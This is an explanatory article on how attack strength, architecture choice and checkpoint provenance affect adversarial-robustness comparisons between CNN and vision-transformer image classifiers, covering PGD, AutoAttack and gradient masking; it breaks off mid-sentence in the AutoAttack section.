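# How weak attacks, outdated architectures and unofficial checkpoints can mislead comparisons of model robustness

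## What a robustness comparison measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers mostly train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 more for testing. Most classifiers belong to one of two families of neural network. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) have dominated since 2012, and vision transformers, adapted from language processing, joined them in 2020. Both are accurate on ordinary photographs but make gross errors on photographs slightly altered to mislead them. In 2021 several research groups reported that vision transformers withstand such alterations better than CNNs. How far that finding can be trusted depends on how the groups measured resistance, which trained models they picked, and whether results from a few models hold for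 both families.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an attacker can alter a network's prediction almost at will by making a change to a test image that is too small to notice. The attacker calculates the change for each image rather than choosing it at random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that a person cannot tell from the original.

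A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change in the input, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the permitted changes as a set S of perturbations. Usually, S lets the attacker change every pixel value in the image by up to a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead allows changes of any size inside one small square, 1/196 of the image, and none outside it.

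A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the prediction worse. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and may, for instance, prepare the image on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target model. Comparisons of CNNs with transformers often use two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. PGD changes the image in small steps to increase the loss, while AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks.

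An ordinary digital image stores each of a pixel's three colour values as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one stored step is 1/255, about 0.0039. A budget of ε = 4/255, about 0.0157, lets an attacker move a red value of 120 anywhere between 116 and 124. A budget of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step, limits the range to 119.745 to 120.255, and saving the image in the ordinary format would round the value back to 120. The changes made by an attack at ε = 0.001 therefore exist only in the numbers given to the network.

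In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If n inputs each move by ε in the direction of their weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. A 224 × 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01, a budget of 0.001 shifts the sum by about 1.5 and a budget of 4/255 by about 23.6. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out; at 0.001 its typical effect would be about 0.004. Deep networks are not linear, but they argued that these networks are close enough to linear for the same accumulation to occur, and the fast one-step attack they built on that assumption fooled a wide variety of models.

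### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack, so an image the model misclassified before the attack lowers both figures. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, because a better attack within the same budget might succeed on some of the images where the first one failed. For this reason, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, call a strong attack critical to avoid overestimating robustness.

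A small experiment by Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, shows that the result of a comparison can depend on the perturbation budget. They trained a CNN, ResNet-50, and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-S, to nearly the same clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, the CNN kept 17.8% accuracy and the transformer 22.1%. At 4/255 both fell to 0.0%, so the models could not be ranked. In other work, one group had found transformers more robust and another had found no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute this disagreement to the groups' different budgets. In their own benchmark, they plot robust accuracy over a range of budgets.

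A fall to zero at 4/255, the budget that researchers have studied most on ImageNet, is normal for models with ordinary training. Such training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images themselves. Nothing in that objective restrains the loss a short distance away from each image, and the accumulation of tiny changes makes a nearby point with high loss easy to find. Adversarial training puts the attack into the objective. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the trainer solves

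$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{\delta \in S}\ L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that does most harm. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights for which even that change does little. In practice the trainer approximates the inner problem with one or a few gradient steps and then updates the weights on the attacked images.

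Adversarial training greatly improves robustness. A ResNet-50 that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained this way kept 34.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and their best model, a large Swin transformer, kept 62.3%. However, the training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 75.9% to 66.1%. Much of the debate over CNNs and transformers still concerns models without adversarial training, which is why some comparisons use budgets as small as 0.001.

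### How the two families process an image

A CNN slides small filters over the image. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 × 3, which the network multiplies with the values beneath it at each position to produce a map of where some pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps. The maps shrink from layer to layer, so a value deep in the network depends on a large part of the image, but only through many local steps. Because a filter's weights are the same at every position, a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears.

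ViT, the first widely successful vision transformer, has almost none of this built in. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took a network designed for sentences and gave it pieces of an image instead of words. At the common input size, the image becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. In each self-attention layer, it then computes how relevant the other patches are to each patch and mixes in their contents in proportion, so any patch can draw on any other from the first layer onward. After a dozen or more of these layers, the network classifies the image using one extra element that has gathered information from all the patches.

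A ViT has little built-in knowledge of spatial relations, so it has to learn them from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization. The ViTs outperformed ResNets when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

Later designs mix features of CNNs and transformers. The earliest CNNs considered here are VGG (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*) and ResNet (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) enlarged ResNet and its training data. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer, producing ConvNeXt. Among the transformers, DeiT (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020,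 *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*) is ViT with a different training procedure, while Swin and LeViT bring back some of the locality of CNNs.

| Architecture | Year | Kind | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 2014 | CNN | 16 to 19 layers with 3 × 3 filters |
| ResNet | 2015 | CNN | Shortcuts that add a block's input to its output |
| BiT | 2019 | CNN | ResNet with changed normalization and large-scale pre-training |
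| ViT | 2020 | Transformer | Self-attention across all patches |
| DeiT | 2020 | Transformer | ViT's design, trained on ImageNet alone |
| Swin | 2021 | Transformer | Self-attention within local windows |
| LeViT | 2021 | Transformer | Self-attention combined with convolutional modules |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | CNN | Transformer design choices without self-attention |

### Two meanings of "robust"

Researchers also use "robustness" for something that involves no attacker: accuracy under distribution shift, when test images differ naturally from the training images. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, mean mainly this, whereas Bai and colleagues test both kinds. Four test sets come up repeatedly:

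- ImageNet-A contains unmodified real photographs that are hard to classify, selected because a ResNet-50 fails on them.
- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, among them art and cartoons.
- Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of ImageNet pictures by style transfer and keeps the overall shapes.

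ImageNet-A consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so almost any other model looks good on it compared with ResNet-50. In the benchmark of Liu, Dong and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on ImageNet-A, while the larger but otherwise similar ResNet-101 scores 5.1%.

Resistance to attack and accuracy under shift can also move in opposite directions. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-50 adversarially, its score on ImageNet-C, where higher is better, fell from 23.3 to 15.3, while its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 35.4% to 40.3%. The claim that "transformers are more robust" can therefore be true on one test and false on another, and results on foggy images or cartoons do not establish how well a model resists attacks.

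### From two trained models to two families

An architecture specifies a model's structure but not its weights. Before anyone can test it, someone has to train it and choose a training recipe, which covers the data, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the schedule, the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the augmentations (random crops, blends and distortions of the training images). A checkpoint is the stored weights of one trained model. It is official if the architecture's authors or the maintainers of a software library released it.

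Researchers attack checkpoints, but the conclusions they draw are often about families. Fu and colleagues describe the common belief that transformers resist attacks better because self-attention captures interactions across the whole image, while CNNs depend on local features that a local disturbance can upset. Getting there from a gap between two checkpoints requires several assumptions. The attack must have been strong enough to find the weaknesses of both models. Each architecture must be a fair representative of its family. And the gap must come from the architecture, which is hard to establish because so much else can differ:

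- The models may differ in size. Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had by default set a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against a ViT-B with about 86 million. Equal parameter counts are no guarantee of a fair match either: Pinto and colleagues point to two versions of ViT-L with about 305 million parameters each, one of which needs four times as much computation as the other.
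- One model may have had more training data. The same BiT network reaches 81.30% clean accuracy on ImageNet after pre-training on 1.28 million images and 85.39% after pre-training on 14.2 million, according to Kolesnikov and colleagues.
- The rest of the recipe counts too. Liu, Mao and colleagues raised ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8% with a longer schedule, a newer optimizer and stronger augmentation, without touching the architecture.
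- Small components can differ that define neither family, such as the activation function (the non-linear step between layers) or the normalization. Transformers made certain versions popular, and ConvNeXt uses them with no self-attention at all.
- Chance plays a part, both in training and in testing. Two runs of one recipe from different random starts give different checkpoints. Fu and colleagues tested on 2,500 random images and Liu, Dong and colleagues ran their white-box attacks on 1,000; near 50% accuracy, samples of those sizes carry standard errors of about 1 and 1.6 percentage points.

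These differences can be large enough to decide a ranking. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained XCiT-S, another vision transformer, with the heavy augmentation usual for such models. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 28.70%, well below the 35.51% that Bai and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With light augmentation and a few other changes to the training recipe, XCiT-S gained 13.1 points and overtook the ResNet-50.

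## The 2021 comparisons and the three faults found in them

The three 2021 studies that Fu and colleagues criticise compared checkpoints that other people had trained. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues) used checkpoints from the creators of ViT and BiT. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues) and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges) used publicly available weights. Each group ran its main attacks on 1,000 ImageNet test images. The designs otherwise had little in common, and the results agree less than later summaries suggest.

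### Models, weights and attacks

In the transformers' names, S, B, L and H stand for small, base, large and huge, and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels. A ResNet-101x3 has 101 layers, each three times as wide as usual.

| | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Five variants of ViT | ViT-S, B and L; three hybrids | ViT-S, B and L; four hybrids |
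| CNNs | Five BiT ResNets | Eight, including ResNets, VGG-16 and MobileNet | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, VGG-16 |
| Source of weights | Authors of ViT and BiT | The libraries timm and torchvision | Public weights |
| Clean accuracy of ViT-B/16 | 77.9% to 84.1%, depending on pre-training | 75.7% | 81.8% |
| Clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 | 76.8% to 80.1%, depending on pre-training | 77.6% (a variant, ResNet50-32x4d) | 79.0% |
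| Main attacks | FGSM, PGD-8 | PGD-40, AutoAttack | FGSM, PGD-10, AutoAttack and others |
| Budget ε | 1/255 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1/255 to 4/255; up to 16/255 for black-box attacks |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues. The number after PGD is the number of steps. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran PGD for eight steps of an eighth of a grey level each, within a budget of one grey level. The steps add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel value reaches its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

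The hybrids are transformers with extra components that capture local detail. ViT-Res feeds the transformer feature maps from a ResNet instead of raw patches. T2T-ViT builds its patches by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces, and TNT runs a second, smaller transformer inside each patch.

The groups also scored their models differently. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report robust accuracy. Aldahdooh and colleagues used only images that all ten of their models classify correctly, so every model starts from 100% and its clean accuracy doesn't directly affect the score. However, this leaves the harder images out of the test set.

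Shao and colleagues define an attack as successful when a model classifies the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly. But their reported success rates fit a different definition, 100% minus robust accuracy, which also counts images the model got wrong before the attack. When they filtered out most of each perturbation, the reported rates were only 0.9 to 4.3 points above the models' clean error rates, which makes sense only if those images were counted. A reported success rate of 51.9% would then mean a robust accuracy of 48.1%.

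### What the studies found

Shao and colleagues report the clearest lead for transformers. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, robust accuracy was 39.8% to 48.1% for the three plain ViTs and 6.1% to 21.6% for the eight CNNs. At 0.003, the ViTs fell to between 5.4% and 8.5%, and no CNN exceeded 0.6%. At 0.01, every model was at zero. The advantage is therefore real, but it appears only for changes smaller than the smallest colour difference an ordinary image file can store.

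The hybrids did worse than the plain ViTs. T2T-ViT-14 kept 12.9%, about the same as the ResNet50-32x4d at 13.2%. Its ranking depended on the attack. Under PGD-40 at the same budget, it kept 37.1% and beat all eight CNNs, but under AutoAttack four of them beat it, two by less than 1.5 points.

Shao and colleagues also ran a small adversarial training experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ViT did no better than a WideResNet, a large CNN. With PGD-based training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.6% for the ViT and 48.4% for the WideResNet. With another training method, the figures were 49.2% and 49.3%. The group trained each model for only 20 epochs and suspected that the ViT needed more data or longer training.

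Bhojanapalli and colleagues had a better design for isolating the effect of training data. They pre-trained each architecture separately on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and Google's JFT-300M, which has 300 million images. They then gave every model a final round of training on ImageNet before testing it. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-8, with the transformer's score first.

| Transformer and CNN (millions of parameters) | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
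|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (86) and ResNet-101x1 (45) | 14.3% / 2.0% | 10.3% / 10.5% | 5.4% / 8.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (86) and ResNet-50x3 (207) | 17.2% / 4.8% | 15.9% / 13.0% | 9.5% / 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 (307) and ResNet-101x3 (401) | 13.0% / 7.3% | 16.2% / 14.4% | 19.7% / 19.5% |
| ViT-L/32 (307) and ResNet-152x4 (965) | 16.0% / 10.5% | 24.7% / 13.9% | 17.6% / 17.9% |

The transformer did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. Their abstract says that ViTs with enough pre-training are at least as robust as ResNets on a broad range of perturbations. That fairly describes their results on distribution shift, where the ViTs were behind at first but overtook the ResNets as the pre-training data grew. Under PGD the pattern was reversed. The ViTs led in every comparison after training on ImageNet alone, but lost that lead after pre-training on JFT-300M. They call the two kinds of model "equally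 vulnerable" to PGD in their closing list of findings. Fu and colleagues nonetheless cite the study among those that found transformers more robust to adversarial attacks.

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran so many attacks that their results are harder to reduce to a ranking. Under PGD-10 at 1/255, ViT-S/16 was the most robust, but the ResNets did about as well as ViT-L/16, T2T-ViT-24 and TNT, and better than ViT-B/16, ViT-Res and T2T-ViT-14. At 4/255 all ten models misclassified at least 98.4% of the images. Two CNNs had the lowest error rates, but by margins too small to mean anything. ViT-S/16 also came first under AutoAttack. The hybrids did best under FGSM and under an attack that only mixes and rescales the colour channels. Under the colour attack, ViT-Res misclassified 5.4% of images, ResNet-50 11.9% and ViT-B/16 15.2%.

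From this they conclude that "vanilla ViT or hybrid-ViT are more robust than CNNs". The conclusion depends on the "or", because some transformer beat all the CNNs for most attacks, but it was not the same transformer each time. With seven transformers and three CNNs in the test, the best transformer would often beat the best CNN even if the two families were equally robust on average.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reached the same conclusion and added MLP-Mixer, an architecture with neither convolutions nor self-attention. Under PGD-20 at 0.3/255 (about 0.0012), ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of images and ResNet-50 86.3%. At 0.1/255, some rankings reversed. A ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone misclassified 44.9% and ResNet-50 35.8%. However, that ViT had misclassified 20.8% of the images before any attack,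 compared with 7.0% for ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues concede that causes other than architecture are nearly impossible to rule out with public checkpoints.

### Why transformers might resist better

Of the three groups, Aldahdooh and colleagues most emphasised the common explanation that self-attention takes in the whole image. They compared maps of the image regions that drive each model's decision and found that the ViT maps highlighted features across the image, while the CNN maps highlighted mainly the centre.

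They also split each adversarial perturbation into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail such as edges and grain. Perturbations against ViTs tended to spread over a wider range of frequencies than those against ResNets. They argued that a wide spread indicates robustness, since the attacker has to disturb more of the spectrum to succeed. This is a correlation across ten models, but under one of the attacks, the perturbations against ResNets had a wider spread than those against ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16.

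Shao and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They argue that CNNs rely on low-level features such as edges and lines, which are high-frequency and easy to disrupt with small perturbations, and that ViTs learn fewer of these features. To test this, they generated PGD perturbations, converted them to frequencies, removed either the high or the low ones, converted the rest back and added the result to the image.

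Two of their models, ViT-S/16 and the CNN ResNet50-32x4d, are easy to compare because both have a clean accuracy of 77.6%, or an error rate of 22.4%. At ε = 0.001, the low-frequency part of the perturbation raised the error rate to 26.0% for ViT-S/16 and 25.0% for ResNet50-32x4d. The high-frequency part raised it to 29.2% and 52.3% respectively, so almost all of the CNN's extra weakness was to the high-frequency part.

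The hybrids also fit this account. Replacing ViT-B/16's raw patches with ResNet features lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7%, although both versions had 87 million parameters and the same pre-training data. The frequency test doesn't show where the reliance on fine detail comes from. The two models with equal clean accuracy also differed in pre-training data and training recipe, and either difference might make a network depend more or less on texture.

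Bhojanapalli and colleagues explain only why ViTs did relatively badly under FGSM, a one-step attack. They suggest that the single large linear layer at the start of a ViT makes the first gradient point to a pattern coordinated over a larger area, which is what a one-step attack needs. With more steps, an attacker can find such patterns for ResNets as well. They did not find that transformers are more robust, and they offer no general reason why transformers should be.

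### The three faults, checked against the studies

In the appendix of *Patch-Fool*, Fu and colleagues write that the evaluation in these works "suffers from one of the following limitations":

1. The studies "only adopt weak attack methods".
2. They "only adopt early ViT designs without considering recently advanced ViT architectures".
3. They "do not adopt the official and latest pretrained models" and have "inferior clean accuracies" as a result.

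The appendix does not specify which studies had which faults or give evidence for any of the faults. It then reports a repeat of the comparison, which again favoured transformers. Readers can check for the faults in each study's own description of its methods.

| Fault | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak attacks | Holds: FGSM and PGD-8 | Does not hold: PGD-40 and AutoAttack | Does not hold: AutoAttack and many others |
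| Only early transformer designs | Holds: the original ViT alone | Holds in part: T2T-ViT, but no DeiT or Swin | Holds in part: T2T-ViT and TNT, but no DeiT, Swin or LeViT |
| Unofficial weights with lower clean accuracy | Does not hold: weights from the architectures' authors | Holds in part: public weights, but low accuracy for two ViTs | Does not hold: public weights with normal accuracy |

The criticism of weak attacks applies only to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, some of whose rankings changed with the strength of the attack. The ResNet did better in nine of the twelve comparisons under FGSM, which takes one step, but the transformer did better in eight under PGD-8, which takes eight steps. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, for example, ResNet-152x4 led ViT-L/32 by 47.2% to 41.6% under FGSM but trailed it by 13.9% to 24.7% under PGD. A stronger attack might change the rankings again,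 and the study has no test that would show whether it does.

Shao and colleagues clearly don't deserve this charge, since they made AutoAttack one of their two main tests. Bai and colleagues followed them in using it. Aldahdooh and colleagues used it too, but they describe its results in less detail than PGD's.

Publication dates partly explain the second fault. DeiT had been out since December 2020, so all three groups could have included it. Swin appeared in March 2021, the same month as the first two studies, and LeViT followed in April, so neither Bhojanapalli and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues had a real chance to test them. Aldahdooh and colleagues published in June and revised their paper in September, so their omission of Swin and LeViT is harder to excuse.

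The word "only" is also too strong for two of the studies. Fu and colleagues say a modern comparison should cover two trends: self-attention within local regions, as in Swin, and the addition of convolutional features, as in LeViT. ViT-Res belongs to the second trend, and T2T-ViT and TNT are also designed to capture local detail. Shao and colleagues had thus already tested designs of that type and found them less robust. Bhojanapalli and colleagues deliberately tested just the original ViT because it consists solely of transformer layers.

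Shao and colleagues come closest to the third fault, the use of unofficial checkpoints. They name the creators of ViT as the source of the weights for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, so the checkpoints look official. But they measured clean accuracies of 75.7% and 79.2%, while Benz and colleagues measured 81.4% and 82.9% for models with the same names and pre-training data. Their CNNs show no such deficit, with ResNet-18 scoring 70.0% in one study and 69.8% in the other. Shao and colleagues give no reason for the gap. Different versions of the weights could cause it, as could a mismatch in how the images were scaled before testing.

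Whatever the cause, the missing six points or so of clean accuracy should, if anything, have made ViT-B/16 look weaker, because losing clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy too. It still kept 39.8% under AutoAttack, against 21.6% for the best CNN. The shortfall is therefore a poor explanation for the transformers' lead in that study, unless the problem that caused it also made the model harder to attack.

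If Fu and colleagues had one study in mind for each fault, they were probably criticizing Bhojanapalli and colleagues for weak attacks, Aldahdooh and colleagues for early designs, and Shao and colleagues for low clean accuracy. Even then, the criticism about early designs is only partly correct.

### Unequal size and unequal training

Bai and colleagues raised two different objections in 2021. One was that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50 with the much larger ViT-B. They directed this objection at both Bhojanapalli and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, but it fits only Shao and colleagues. In three of the four pairs that Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared, the ResNet is the larger model, and in one of those it has three times as many parameters as the transformer.

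The closest match in size in Shao and colleagues' study is between T2T-ViT-14, with 22 million parameters, and ResNet50-32x4d, with 25 million. Both were trained only on ImageNet, and they were practically tied under AutoAttack. Aldahdooh and colleagues found their ResNets more robust than T2T-ViT-14 under PGD. So the transformer showed no advantage when size and data were roughly equal, though T2T-ViT-14 is a hybrid and the result may not apply to plain ViTs. Size doesn't seem to explain the plain ViTs' robustness, since ViT-S/16, with 49 million parameters, kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than ViT-L/16, with 304 million.

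The other objection was that the two families had different training recipes. Shao and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their plain ViTs were pre-trained on 14 million images and most of their CNNs were not, so they added two CNNs pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images. These kept only 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the ResNet50-32x4d with no extra data. This is good evidence that more data alone did not make the ViTs robust. It doesn't show whether the rest of the ViT recipe did, which Bai and colleagues later tested by exchanging parts of the recipes between the families.

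The objection about data applies least to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who pre-trained both model families on the same datasets, but their results are also the best reason to take it seriously. With the architectures and attack unchanged, ViT-B/16 led ResNet-101x1 by 12.3 points under PGD when both were trained on ImageNet alone, was level with it after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, and trailed it by 2.7 points after pre-training on JFT-300M.

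## How an attack that is too weak inflates robust accuracy

In the study by Shao and colleagues, T2T-ViT-14 had higher robust accuracy than four CNNs under PGD-40, but not under AutoAttack at the same budget. PGD-40 had missed weaknesses that AutoAttack found, and it had missed more in the transformer than in the CNNs.

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. For N test images with correct labels y, it is

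$$R^{*}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one. A single harmful δ anywhere in S is enough to make an image count as 0. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes. If it succeeds, the image is certainly vulnerable. If it fails, either the image is robust or the attack missed something. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than R*, but never lower.

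*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible for ImageNet models. Random testing is not a substitute, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately look for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

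For some small models, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One classifier of handwritten digits has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its developers had reported 96.38%, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured 93.96% with AutoAttack. The true value must lie between 93.32% and 93.96%, so the original test overstated it by at least 2.4 points.

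In a comparison, what matters is whether the attack overstates both models equally. If e is the overestimate for each model, then

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(e_{\text{transformer}}-e_{\text{CNN}})$$

A weak attack still gives the right gap between two models' robust accuracies if it overestimates both by the same amount. Unequal overestimates can shrink the gap, enlarge it or reverse it.

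### From one gradient step to many

FGSM changes the image in a single move:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient contains one number for each of the image's 150,528 colour values, and FGSM uses only the signs of these numbers. With a budget of 4/255, a red value of 120 becomes 124 if raising it increases the loss and 116 if lowering it does. If the loss were linear, no other attack within the budget could do better. In a real network the gradient changes as the colour values change, so a sign that was correct at the original image may be wrong by the time the values have moved by 4. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linear networks are, not to test robustness seriously, and they warn against using it alone.

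PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. Suppose the step is one grey level and a random start has moved the red value from 120 to 118. Six upward steps take it to 124. A seventh would take it to 125, so the projection puts it back to 124. If changes in the other pixels mean that a lower red value now does more harm, the sign flips and the value moves down. FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε and no random start.

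### What makes PGD weak

An attack with too few steps stops before it finds the worst change it could reach. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one grey level each, although one case needed a million. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites two flawed evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps.

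However, more steps don't always help. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes, and the loss tended to level off early, below what a better search could reach. Steps that are too large skip over the most harmful points, while steps that are too small keep the attack close to where it began. The best step size also varied from model to model, so a study that uses one fixed size for a CNN and a transformer may test one of them with a weaker attack.

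The starting point matters because the loss has many local peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is nearby. Testers can restart PGD from several random points and count an image as robust only if every run fails. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that these restarts can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more.

The choice of loss can do even more damage. A classifier computes a score, or logit, z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class y, whose gradient is

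$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The sum runs over the wrong classes, whose probabilities are all close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the correct answer, so the gradient is close to zero too. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers round. If the correct class's logit is 20 higher than a wrong class's, the wrong class's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying all logits by ten reduces that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the network's decisions haven't changed.

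Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30% that kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack with the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% when they used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective. Training recipes affect how confident a network is, so this problem could in principle also distort a comparison between two ordinary networks.

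### Masked gradients

Researchers speak of masked gradients when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some operation has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable.
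- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence adds randomness to the image or the network.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation so many times that the gradient becomes unusably large or small.

Designers can mask gradients without meaning to. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined passed its outputs through the function log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. The defence failed once the function was removed.

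Another defence, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the plateau the image is on. The defence's developers tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and claimed a robust accuracy of 50.0% at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps. 100 steps of this attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

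### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that results would no longer depend on how well the tester tuned the attack. Two of its parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set iterations, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point it has found.

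- APGD-CE maximizes the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps. It was the best single part against defences that use randomness, because it pushes confidence in the correct class as low as possible and the image is then likely to stay misclassified when the randomness changes.
- APGD-T aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss and catches models whose cross-entropy gradient has vanished.
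- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a given wrong class, again for nine classes. It can succeed on some models with masked gradients.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model. It catches models whose gradients are useless.

In its basic form, the DLR loss is

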